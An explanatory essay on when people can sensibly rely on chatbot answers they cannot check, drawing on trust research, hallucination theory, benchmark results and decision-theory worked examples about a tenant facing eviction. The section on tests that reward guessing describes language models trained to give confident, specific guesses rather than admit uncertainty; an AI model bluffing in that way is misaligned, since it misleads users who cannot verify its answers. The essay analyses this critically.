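# When to Rely on Language-Model Answers You Cannot Check: Law, Climate Research and Crime Statistics

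## What it means to rely on an answer you cannot check

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are systems trained to produce text, and many can also search the web. People now ask them questions they would once have taken to a solicitor, a librarian or a press office. The answers arrive within seconds and usually read well, but the person asking often has no practical way to check them and must still decide whether to act on them. Engineers and psychologists studied a version of that decision long before chatbots existed, in people using autopilots and factory controllers, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

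A tenant who has received an eviction notice asks a chatbot whether it is valid. A council officer drafting a drainage plan asks what research has found about flood risk in the area. A reporter asks how many robberies the city had last year. Each gets back a few confidently worded paragraphs, but the consequences of a mistake would differ greatly. The tenant may lose her home, or leave one she had a right to keep. The officer's mistake may stay in the plan for years before a wet winter exposes it. The reporter's mistake will be in print the next morning, and any reader who checks the official table can point it out.

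### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a language model means acting on its answer. Intentions and circumstances come between the two, and circumstances can keep trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

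People can also depend on a system in which they have little or no confidence, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". A tenant with a hearing on Monday and no money for a lawyer may be in that position. Students can be too. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited their instructors and teaching assistants with more authority than AI systems but turned more to the AI, largely because it was socially easier to approach. The interviews don't show how common this is, but they suggest that a survey asking people whether they trust chatbots would be a poor guide to what they do with the answers.

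In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. They point out that a user may recognise that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway. A user may also reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it.

### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two opposite failures in how people use automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a system that would have helped, which they said was commonly caused by too many false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before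 running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

With language models, overreliance is acting on a wrong answer and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Underreliance attracts less research, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats it as potentially just as harmful. For example, a tenant who rejects a correct answer that her notice to leave is defective may move out unnecessarily. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomized study from 2024 in which ChatGPT, given complex case histories, reasoned better about diagnoses than doctors did, with or without ChatGPT's help. The paper cautiously suggests that the doctors may have resisted good advice. The version of ChatGPT tested is long out of date, but the pattern may still hold.

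Appropriate reliance should lie between these failures, but researchers have not agreed on how to define it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the definitions still fragmented. The older approach measures only whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A stricter one, from 2023, measures whether they can tell the two apart. It looks at cases where a person's first judgement differs from the AI's, and checks whether people who started out wrong switched to the right answer and whether people who started out right kept theirs despite bad advice. It focuses on disagreement because a person who had already worked out the answer before seeing the AI agree does not show an ability to tell good advice from bad.

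Both approaches require knowing the correct answers, which the experimenters do. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants also made their own decision before seeing the advice. The tenant doesn't know the correct answer and quite possibly had no opinion before seeing the advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a more basic objection to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy instead. Relying on the AI is appropriate if you have reason to expect it to do better than you would, and inappropriate otherwise. If a person gets 60% of such decisions right and the AI gets 99.999%,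 deferring to the AI is appropriate even when it errs.

This is much closer to what a user without an answer key needs, since she can apply it before she knows the outcome. For the tenant, though, the standard is too low. Her own guess about the notice may be no better than chance, so almost any chatbot would beat it, and she might do far better by ringing a housing charity. The comparison also leaves out what she stands to lose. It is more useful to define appropriate reliance as acting on answers that are good enough for the purpose, and no others. What counts as good enough depends on the model's accuracy, the stakes and the time or money a check would take, which a user can weigh at least roughly.

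### What counts as a check

Checking an answer means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on the model that gave it, such as the text of the statute, the police force's published table or what a hydrologist says over the phone. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not a check, and neither is reading its explanation and finding it sensible. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that an explanation cannot be relied on to show how the model reached its answer, and that explanations optimized to sound plausible may mislead.

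An explanation can still make an answer checkable if it includes something the user can test. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through, which a person can confirm only by solving the maze, unless the AI also draws a path that she can trace in a few seconds. If the drawn path hits a wall, she still doesn't know whether the maze has a way through, because another path may exist. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, one drawn path is not much use, because she would need the shortest route to each exit.

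Legal answers are lopsided in the same way. If the answer is "The notice is invalid because it gives you too few days," someone who knows the required period can check it by counting the days. If the answer is "The notice is valid," checking it requires knowing every possible defect and ruling each one out. So the same question could get the tenant an answer that is fairly easy to check or one that is almost impossible to check.

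Checking an answer also doesn't guarantee that you will catch an error in it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly argues that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can be hard for a person, who makes mistakes while doing it.

### Why a user cannot check

Psychologists who study groups have asked when one member can show the others that an answer is right. Fok and Weld report the psychologists' four conditions: the group shares a system of terms and rules; it has enough information; members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution; and the member who solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show them. With a little adaptation, failures of these conditions are also the main reasons a person cannot check a chatbot's answer.

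The tenant lacks the skill to check the answer. She may have the housing statute open in another window and be unable to tell whether a clause covers her kind of tenancy. According to official guidance to judges, quoted by Today's Family Lawyer in *Judicial guidance on AI*, people in court without a lawyer "rarely have the skills independently to verify legal information" from chatbots, and may not know that chatbots are prone to error. Among the users surveyed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), most failures to verify seemed to stem from a lack of expertise. Reading more will not necessarily help such a user, since she may misread a second source just as she would misread the first.

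Lack of access is a different problem. The council officer may be able to understand a hydrology paper but be unable to get past the journal's paywall. The reporter may want a figure that the police have not yet released, and skill will not help her get it. In such cases, a library card, a friendly academic or a few weeks' wait can make the answer checkable.

Experts may also lack the time to check an answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that skilled professionals can accept plausible but wrong output when they lack the time or resources to examine it, and that people may default to the model's answer when a task demands more attention than they can give. A reporter with ten minutes to deadline and forty figures in her draft could check any one of them, but not all.

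The hardest cases are questions on which experts disagree, because the evidence does not settle the answer. The officer's question may be one of these. Even if researchers dispute what will flood, someone with the skill and library access can check a summary against what they have published. The danger is that the summary leaves out the dispute. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes AI synthesis as tending towards "false consensus", smoothing over real scholarly disagreements. An officer who opens the one paper cited and finds that it supports the summary still won't know about the papers that disagree.

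### Checkable for whom

Whether an answer is uncheckable therefore depends on the user and the question together. An answer is uncheckable when the user cannot check it with a worthwhile amount of effort, whether or not an expert could. A housing lawyer might recognise the rule in the chatbot's paragraph about the eviction notice and quickly check it by looking up one section, but her client could not. Fok and Weld place verifiability on a spectrum, where the position depends on the decision maker, the task and the explanation that comes with the answer.

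The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, advises judges that AI tools can help them track down things they already know well enough to recognise as right, but are badly suited to researching anything new to them that they have no means of confirming. Irish judges have similar advice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges* (2025).

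That advice is sound for a judge, who has legal training and a law library. For the tenant, it would rule out nearly every legal question she has, because she would recognise almost none of the material on housing law. The guidance quoted in Today's Family Lawyer acknowledges that chatbots may be the only source of advice some litigants receive. Without an unverified answer, they may have no answer at all, and a flat prohibition would then make them rely on chatbots too little.

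### Answers from training and answers from documents

It also matters where the model got its material. A model may answer only from what it absorbed in training, or software may fetch documents when the question comes in and add them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The second method is called retrieval, or "retrieval-augmented generation", and the same chatbot may work either way depending on its settings and the question. Without retrieval, the user has no source to compare with the answer, which Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier". With retrieval she usually gets links, but the model still selects and summarizes the sources and may misrepresent them. Gogovi's students at Lehigh University learn to check every reference that a general chatbot produces without retrieval, but only a sample of what a specialist tool extracts directly from a paper. Retrieval therefore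 helps users who lack access or time much more than those who lack skill. The tenant, for example, may find that one link leads to a statute she cannot interpret and another to a letting agent's blog.

### Stakes, and the kinds of task that result

Stakes are what is lost if the user acts on a wrong answer, including whether the loss can be undone. They depend on how the answer is used as well as on the question. Almost nothing is at stake if the reporter wants a robbery count only for her own orientation, but much more is if she puts it in a headline about a crime wave. Sometimes a third party compensates the user for the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A tenant who has asked a general-purpose chatbot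 should not count on a similar remedy, and compensation months later would not get her flat back.

Many tasks are low-stakes, so it hardly matters whether someone relies on the answer. If a chatbot rewords a birthday message clumsily, little follows. Other tasks are checkable, and it is sensible to check them, with more care as the stakes rise. The reporter's question usually belongs in this group, because once the official table is out, looking up the figure takes minutes and printing it unchecked would be hard to excuse. The remaining tasks are both high-stakes and uncheckable. The tenant's question is one of these for as long as she has no adviser, and so is the officer's if he must commit public money based on papers he cannot get or cannot assess. Tasks can move between groups. For example, one call to an advice service may give the tenant a way to check her answer.

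In the remaining combination, low-stakes and uncheckable, any single answer matters very little, but many of them together can build unwarranted trust. Someone might ask how a village custom began, repeat the answer at dinner and never learn whether it was true. Lee and See count a system's past and present performance among the main things on which people base their trust, and a long run of unchecked answers can easily feel like a run of good performance. They also distinguish trust in one function of a system from trust in the whole system. A user who has formed a good general opinion of her chatbot from a hundred such answers may rely on that opinion when she asks it about an eviction notice.

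## How language models produce wrong answers that look right

A chatbot's wrong answers mostly look like its right ones, so a user who trusts it because of answers she never checked has little warning when one is wrong. An answer goes through several steps between the question and the finished text, and an error at any step comes out in the same tidy paragraphs.

### From question to text

Sadeddine and colleagues describe how a chatbot produces a reply. The chatbot combines the user's question with instructions that the provider wrote in advance and, if it uses retrieval, the documents it fetched. The model then writes its reply by predicting one word after another, and no step in this process checks the reply against the facts.

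A model may give a wrong answer that looks right because the question was ambiguous or left something out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The whole answer may be true of mobiles. A tenant who forgets to mention that her landlord lives in the house could likewise get an accurate account of rules that do not apply to her.

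If the model answers from training, it may recall a fact wrongly or make one up. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each of these answers is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. A model can also be wrong because it faithfully reproduces a mistake or popular misconception from its training text.

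Retrieval reduces such errors but introduces others. The software may fetch a rule that parliament has repealed, or a page about the wrong country. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that an assistant may cite a page that merely cites the original source, invent a source, or attach a made-up answer to a real source. A citation is misgrounded if the page exists but does not support the statement. A reader who checks only that the link opens will miss this.

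A model can also misread the right document. The data company Surge AI runs a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called Chartography, in which models interpret specialist graphics such as contour maps. A council officer planning drainage might well give a model such a map. Three of the strongest models of autumn 2026 scored 71.6% (Gemini 4 Argon), 71% (GPT-6 Astra) and 66.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) on the benchmark.

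A model may also reason or calculate badly from material it has read correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it harder to count single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Newer models that work this way make fewer such mistakes. Finding the right document does not prevent them, though, so a chatbot could find the correct notice period for the tenant and still miscount the days.

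A model can also make an early mistake, reason soundly from it and reach a wrong answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model answered a question about a photographed butterfly. The model identified the right family but the wrong genus, then described the range of that genus, and so placed a South American butterfly in Europe. Its explanation was as coherent as it would have been if the genus had been right.

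Finally, an answer may drop a source's qualifications. The source may call a figure provisional, or report that an effect appeared in two of nine river basins, and the answer may leave that out. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, giving 30 September where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. They attribute this partly to how developers test models, since most tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty or leaving out a doubtful detail.

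### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, start their explanation with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns and almost every document contains more examples of them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so training on a million of them would not help a model predict another person's.

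They make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is producing a valid statement, and the other is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that produces statements can also serve as a judge, if we count as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. So where judging is hard, producing must go wrong too. For a judge facing an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, the result is roughly:

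rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged

A model that judged statements no better than a coin toss would misjudge half of them, and almost everything it produced would be wrong. The full formula subtracts two corrections. The first matters when a question has few possible wrong answers, but it is small for a birthday, which has 364. The second measures poor calibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often statements are valid. Kalai and colleagues argue that this mismatch is usually small after pretraining.

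For facts without a pattern, they use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. Turing's method puts the chance that her next bird will be a new species at about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents repeat it. They are more likely to be wrong about people whose birthday appears only in an obituary, or nowhere.

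The argument does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", though it would be of little use to the tenant. Their bound applies to models that imitate the whole range of their training text. It assumes that the text contains no errors, so real error rates may be higher.

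The mathematical definition of a fact also differs from the ordinary idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and observes that this version counts any statement the source documents could contain as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but only by assuming that all the training text is valid.

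The theory helps a user judge which kinds of question are risky, but she can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is wrong, because she cannot count how often the fact appeared in training. The reporter can still guess that far more documents mention her country's capital than mention last year's robbery count for one city.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this stage because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure, and a developer who keeps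 the highest-scoring version will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

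p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t, so the model should answer only then. With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At 90%, the expected score is zero. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should say that it doesn't know, even though its answer would probably have been right.

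A nine-point penalty for a wrong answer is severe in a pub quiz but perhaps mild when the question is about an eviction. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, although they think this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided that the instructions state them.

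Their account of the incentive is convincing, but the paper does not include an experiment showing that a change in scoring reduced hallucinations, so it is unclear how much of the problem the scoring explains. Search would not remove the incentive either, because when a search turns up nothing conclusive, a guess still scores better on an ordinary benchmark than admitting ignorance.

### Why fluency says little about truth

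People reasonably take fluent writing as a sign that a person knows the subject, since someone who writes three clear paragraphs on notice periods has usually had to learn about them. But a language model learns to write clearly from all its training text, and can write clearly about subjects that text barely covers. A garbled answer would still be a bad sign, but the best models rarely produce one.

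Figures and citations work the same way, because their form is a pattern and their content often isn't. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation:

- ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002.
- DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005.
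- Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

The real dissertation, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", dates from 2001. All three false titles are plausible for a computer scientist, and each comes with a real university and a credible year. Anyone comparing the three answers would know that at most one can be right, but a user who asked only one chatbot would see nothing wrong. Invented court cases are convincing in the same way, because they include parties, a year and a page number. Similarly, a robbery count with two digits swapped looks as official as the correct one.

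Correct details can make a nearby error harder to spot. In another example from Cheng and colleagues, a model correctly identified a photographed Mexican locomotive and the museum that keeps it. It then dated the model line to 1939 and this engine to 1945, but the reference answer gives 1949. A reader who knew the museum was right would have had more reason to believe the dates.

### What current tests measure without search

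Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides one of the most current general measures of how often language models give wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions in fields including law, health and business. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the October 2026 version, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The models have no search or other tools, so they must answer from training.

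The headline score runs from −100 to 100. It adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores abstentions such as "I don't know". A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5, which deducts 1 point for each wrong answer.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. The order changes because the models differ in how often they abstain. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of questions wrong and abstained or answered only partly on about 10%. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and did not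 fully answer the rest.

A person who cannot check answers may prefer the less knowledgeable model if its answers are more often right. Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers were right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 9 points for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about +18 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130. Both models might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

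The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, because it mostly abstained or gave part of an answer when it did not have the right one. This does not mean that 96% of its answers were right. It was not in the top three on the headline score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

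Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. When the original version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57% on that version, from GPT-5.5. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but 68% probably reflects a real advance, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

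### With search, and with a document supplied

The FACTS benchmarks, which Cheng and colleagues at Google published in December 2025, test the sources of an answer separately. FACTS Parametric asks for single facts from memory. Every answer is in Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only questions that a set of open models found difficult. FACTS Search lets the model use a search tool. FACTS Grounding supplies a document and tests whether a long response stays within what it supports. (A fourth test covers questions about images.) These are some of the results:

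| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

All five models predate autumn 2026. In March 2026, a newsletter called The Aggregate Digest reported somewhat higher top scores. It listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as highest both from memory (78.93%) and with search (85.56%), and GPT-5.2 as highest from a supplied document (76.17%).

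Most of these models did much better with search. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 30.6% to 73.2%. But the tests use different questions, so the gap is not a clean measure of what search adds. The last column shows that chatbots can still make unsupported claims when they are given the right document. Even the best of the 15 models tested failed on about a quarter of responses. A long response can fail because of one unsupported claim, so the share of false sentences may be lower.

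Both companies use language models to grade the answers, and these graders also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their automatic grader for image questions with human raters. On a standard measure of agreement, it scored 78.2 out of 100 for spotting contradictions and 72.3 for judging whether an answer covered the essential facts. A difference of a point or two between models' scores therefore means little.

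### Why a general error rate does not transfer

A model that gets 70% of a benchmark's questions right does not necessarily have a 70% chance of answering the tenant's question correctly, because the score depends heavily on which questions the testers chose. Testers often remove easy questions, since a test that every model passes cannot separate good models from better ones. Adding a thousand easy questions about capital cities would raise the score without changing the model.

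An average score can also combine very different accuracy rates. A model could score 70% by getting 98% of often-repeated facts right and 42% of rare ones, if the test had equal numbers of each. Few questions would then have a 70% chance of being answered correctly. Using a score for law alone helps only a little, because it still mixes famous constitutional rules with obscure local ones, and the tenant does not know which kind her question involves.

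The form of the task matters as much as the subject. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, caution that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. Their example is a study of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on puzzles about rearranging blocks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, 40 out of 100 were valid at the first attempt. When it judged plans, it correctly accepted 54 of 55 valid ones (98%) but correctly rejected only 7 of 45 invalid ones (16%).

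Most benchmark questions also have a single short answer, whereas the tenant gets several paragraphs. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. In practice the errors may cluster, as they did with the butterfly. A count of errors also doesn't measure how serious each one is. The tenant may come to no harm if the answer gives the wrong year for a housing statute, but she could lose her flat if it gives the wrong deadline for replying to the court.

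## Weighing accuracy, stakes and the cost of checking

The tenant therefore needs more than an error rate to decide whether to act on an answer. She also has to consider what she gains if the answer is right, what she loses if it is wrong, and how much time or money it would take to check. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these in a short formula.

### When acting on an answer pays

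Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that she may take £300 off her rent to cover a repair she paid for. If the answer is right, she is £300 better off. If it is wrong, she falls into arrears, her landlord takes her to court and she ends up losing £10,000. If she ignores the answer and pays the full rent, nothing changes. (These are made-up figures.)

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, G the gain from acting on a right answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. On average, acting is worth:

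pG − (1 − p)L

Not acting is worth zero, so acting pays if pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

p > L/(G + L)

For the tenant, the threshold is 10,000/10,300, or about 97.1%. If p is 95%, acting on the answer is worth 0.95 × 300 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −£215 on average, so she should pay the full rent even though the answer is very probably right. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for abstention works the same way, with points instead of money.

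### When a check pays

Now suppose she can check the answer at a cost c, and that the check catches a share d of errors. Each time it catches one, she pays her rent as usual and avoids the loss. The check therefore saves (1 − p)dL on average, and it is worth making if:

(1 − p)dL > c

A £30 session with a housing adviser who catches 95% of errors would save an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × £10,000 = £475. Consulting the adviser and acting only on an approved answer is then worth −£215 + £475 − £30 = £230. This probably understates the adviser's value, since someone who spots an error can often supply the right answer too.

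She could instead spend an evening reading the statute. If her time is also worth £30 but she would catch only 20% of errors, the check saves £100 and brings the total to −£145. The check is worth making by the formula, since it improves on acting unchecked, but she would still do better to pay the rent. When relying on an unchecked answer loses money on average, a check must also raise the total above zero, which here means catching at least 49% of errors.

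The adviser and the evening of reading have the same c, so the whole difference between them comes from d, which quantifies the distinction Blanchard and colleagues draw between attempted and successful verification. They also observe that links to sources lower the cost of checking, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. For the tenant, a link to the statute reduces c but has little effect on d.

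### When doing nothing is costly

Paying the rent was a safe alternative, but a tenant who has received an eviction notice may not have one. Suppose the chatbot suggests how to respond by Friday's deadline, and missing the deadline would cost her £2,000. The other figures stay the same.

| | Doing nothing costs nothing | Doing nothing loses £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | −£2,000 |
| Act on the answer unchecked | −£215 | −£215 |
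| Check it herself, then decide | −£145 | −£165 |
| Have an expert check it, then decide | +£230 | +£135 |

The checks are worth slightly less in the second column because a caught error now leaves her with the £2,000 loss. An expert's check is still best, but if she cannot get one, even relying on the answer unchecked is far better than doing nothing. If N is the loss from doing nothing, the threshold becomes (L − N)/(G + L), which lowers it here from 97.1% to 77.7%.

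A check can also reject right answers. Suppose the tenant reads the statute herself, misreads it, and rejects one right answer in ten. In the rent example this costs her about £29 on average, because each mistake forfeits only £300. With the eviction deadline, each mistake forfeits the £300 and adds a £2,000 loss. Her own check would then be worth −£384, which is worse than acting without one.

Samani and Atkeson ask whether GPT-4's 100 checks of plans for moving blocks were worth making, counting both the invalid plans it accepted and the valid plans it rejected. GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid plans, so the answer depends on how much harm a bad plan does.

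### Small stakes and long answers

The same formula shows why most everyday answers need no check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which bus goes to the museum, and the answer has a 90% chance of being right. The right bus would save her £2 worth of time, and the wrong one would waste £5 worth. Acting on the answer is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 71%, and at 90% she gains £1.30 worth of time on average. A perfect check would save her only another 50p worth on average, so it isn't worth making if it takes £1 worth of her time.

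People seem to make some allowance for stakes without calculating them explicitly. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely on an AI less when a right answer matters a lot, such as when it could keep them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

A long answer can fall short of a high threshold even when each of its claims meets it. Suppose the advice about the rent rests on 20 separate claims, each 98% likely to be right. Each claim meets the 97.1% threshold, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67%, and acting on the answer would lose about £3,100 on average. For the whole answer to meet the threshold, each claim would have to be about 99.85% likely to be right.

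Her decision may depend on only a few of the claims, such as what kind of tenancy she has and whether she had to warn the landlord before paying for the repair. Even with three claims that are each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 94%, so she should check these first.

### Avoiding high-stakes answers you cannot check

People who advise the public about chatbots would largely accept this arithmetic, but they differ over which quantities deserve the most attention. In *Poisonous Mushrooms and Doggie Passports*, a lesson from their online course on language models, Bergstrom and West focus on the stakes and on whether the user can check the answer. They think the worst time to rely on an AI is when the stakes are high and the user cannot readily verify the answer.

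They give two examples. In the first, Amazon sold error-ridden, AI-generated guides to identifying mushrooms, and a man on Reddit claimed that one had put a family in hospital. In the second, a woman asked a veterinary chatbot about her dog's diarrhoea. It recommended euthanasia, perhaps unnecessarily, and suggested local vets who could do it, and she followed the advice. Both stories are second-hand, and the veterinary one became known because the company's chief executive boasted in a lecture about how persuasive the chatbot was. The stories show how large L can be, but not how often such errors happen.

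Bergstrom and West give the contrasting example of a dog owner travelling from the United States to Canada who needs to know what papers her dog requires. They suggest asking a chatbot for links to the relevant government sites. When they tried this, ChatGPT led them to a Canadian government page with the information they needed. The owner doesn't have to trust the chatbot, because she will act on the official page. They advise, "Don't let LLMs tell you what to do," but recommend using them for things to try if you can test the suggestions easily and safely.

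In the formula, this policy suits a large L and a small d. The user also doesn't have to estimate p, which she usually can't do well. The policy works well when doing nothing is safe. Nobody has to eat a wild mushroom, and the possible gain is only a meal, so almost no realistic accuracy would justify the risk. The dog's owner could probably have waited for a second opinion. But the lesson has no example of someone like the tenant with a Friday deadline, for whom not acting is also dangerous.

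### Comparing the chatbot with the help you could get

The access-to-justice argument starts with people who may have no other legal advice. It makes little sense for them to reject a chatbot for being worse than a lawyer they were never going to see.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposes a similar test for any field. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, written for his newsletter One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was the leading model, he asks whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do a better job than the best person actually able to help. He thought AI might already meet this standard as a business co-founder or a coach for people with no access to either, where the risks were manageable because a human still made the decisions. He did not think the models of the time could provide education, health care or mental health care well or safely.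 But he noted that for many people the best available human is "nobody", and he wanted experts to study those uses quickly.

This position puts most weight on N and on the accuracy of other advisers. The tenant can use it to decide whom to consult, but not whether to act. In the rent example, suppose the only person she can ask is a friend who is right 90% of the time. Following the friend is worth −£730 on average and following the chatbot −£215, so the chatbot passes Mollick's test. But because both values are negative, she should ignore both and pay her rent.

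Mollick later added a condition that partly solves this. In One Useful Thing's *15 times to use ai and 5 not to*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, he recommends AI where it is better than the best available human and its failures will not lead to worse outcomes. If this means a wrong answer must leave the user no worse off than doing nothing, L cannot exceed N. The threshold then falls to zero or below, and any chance of a right answer is enough to justify using AI. This rule is very safe, but it would exclude the tenant in both examples, since a wrong answer costs her £10,000 and doing nothing costs £2,000 at most. He also rules out AI in high-stakes situations where errors could be catastrophic. His practical advice is therefore closer to Bergstrom and West's than the phrase "best available human" suggests.

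He also doesn't treat passing the test as a reason to skip checks. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that once a model is good enough, people tend to "fall asleep at the wheel" and stop checking its results. He later wrote in *On Working with Wizards*, a September 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that users were moving from working alongside AI to being its audience. That shift might make the problem worse, because a user who sees only the finished work has fewer chances to notice where it went wrong.

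Mollick's calculation for office work, in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, has three variables: how long the task would take a person, how likely the AI is to produce acceptable work on a given attempt, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate that work. The last of these includes c. The calculation has no separate term for L, which is reasonable if the user can recognise and discard a bad result. The tenant can't recognise one, so the calculation isn't much use to her.

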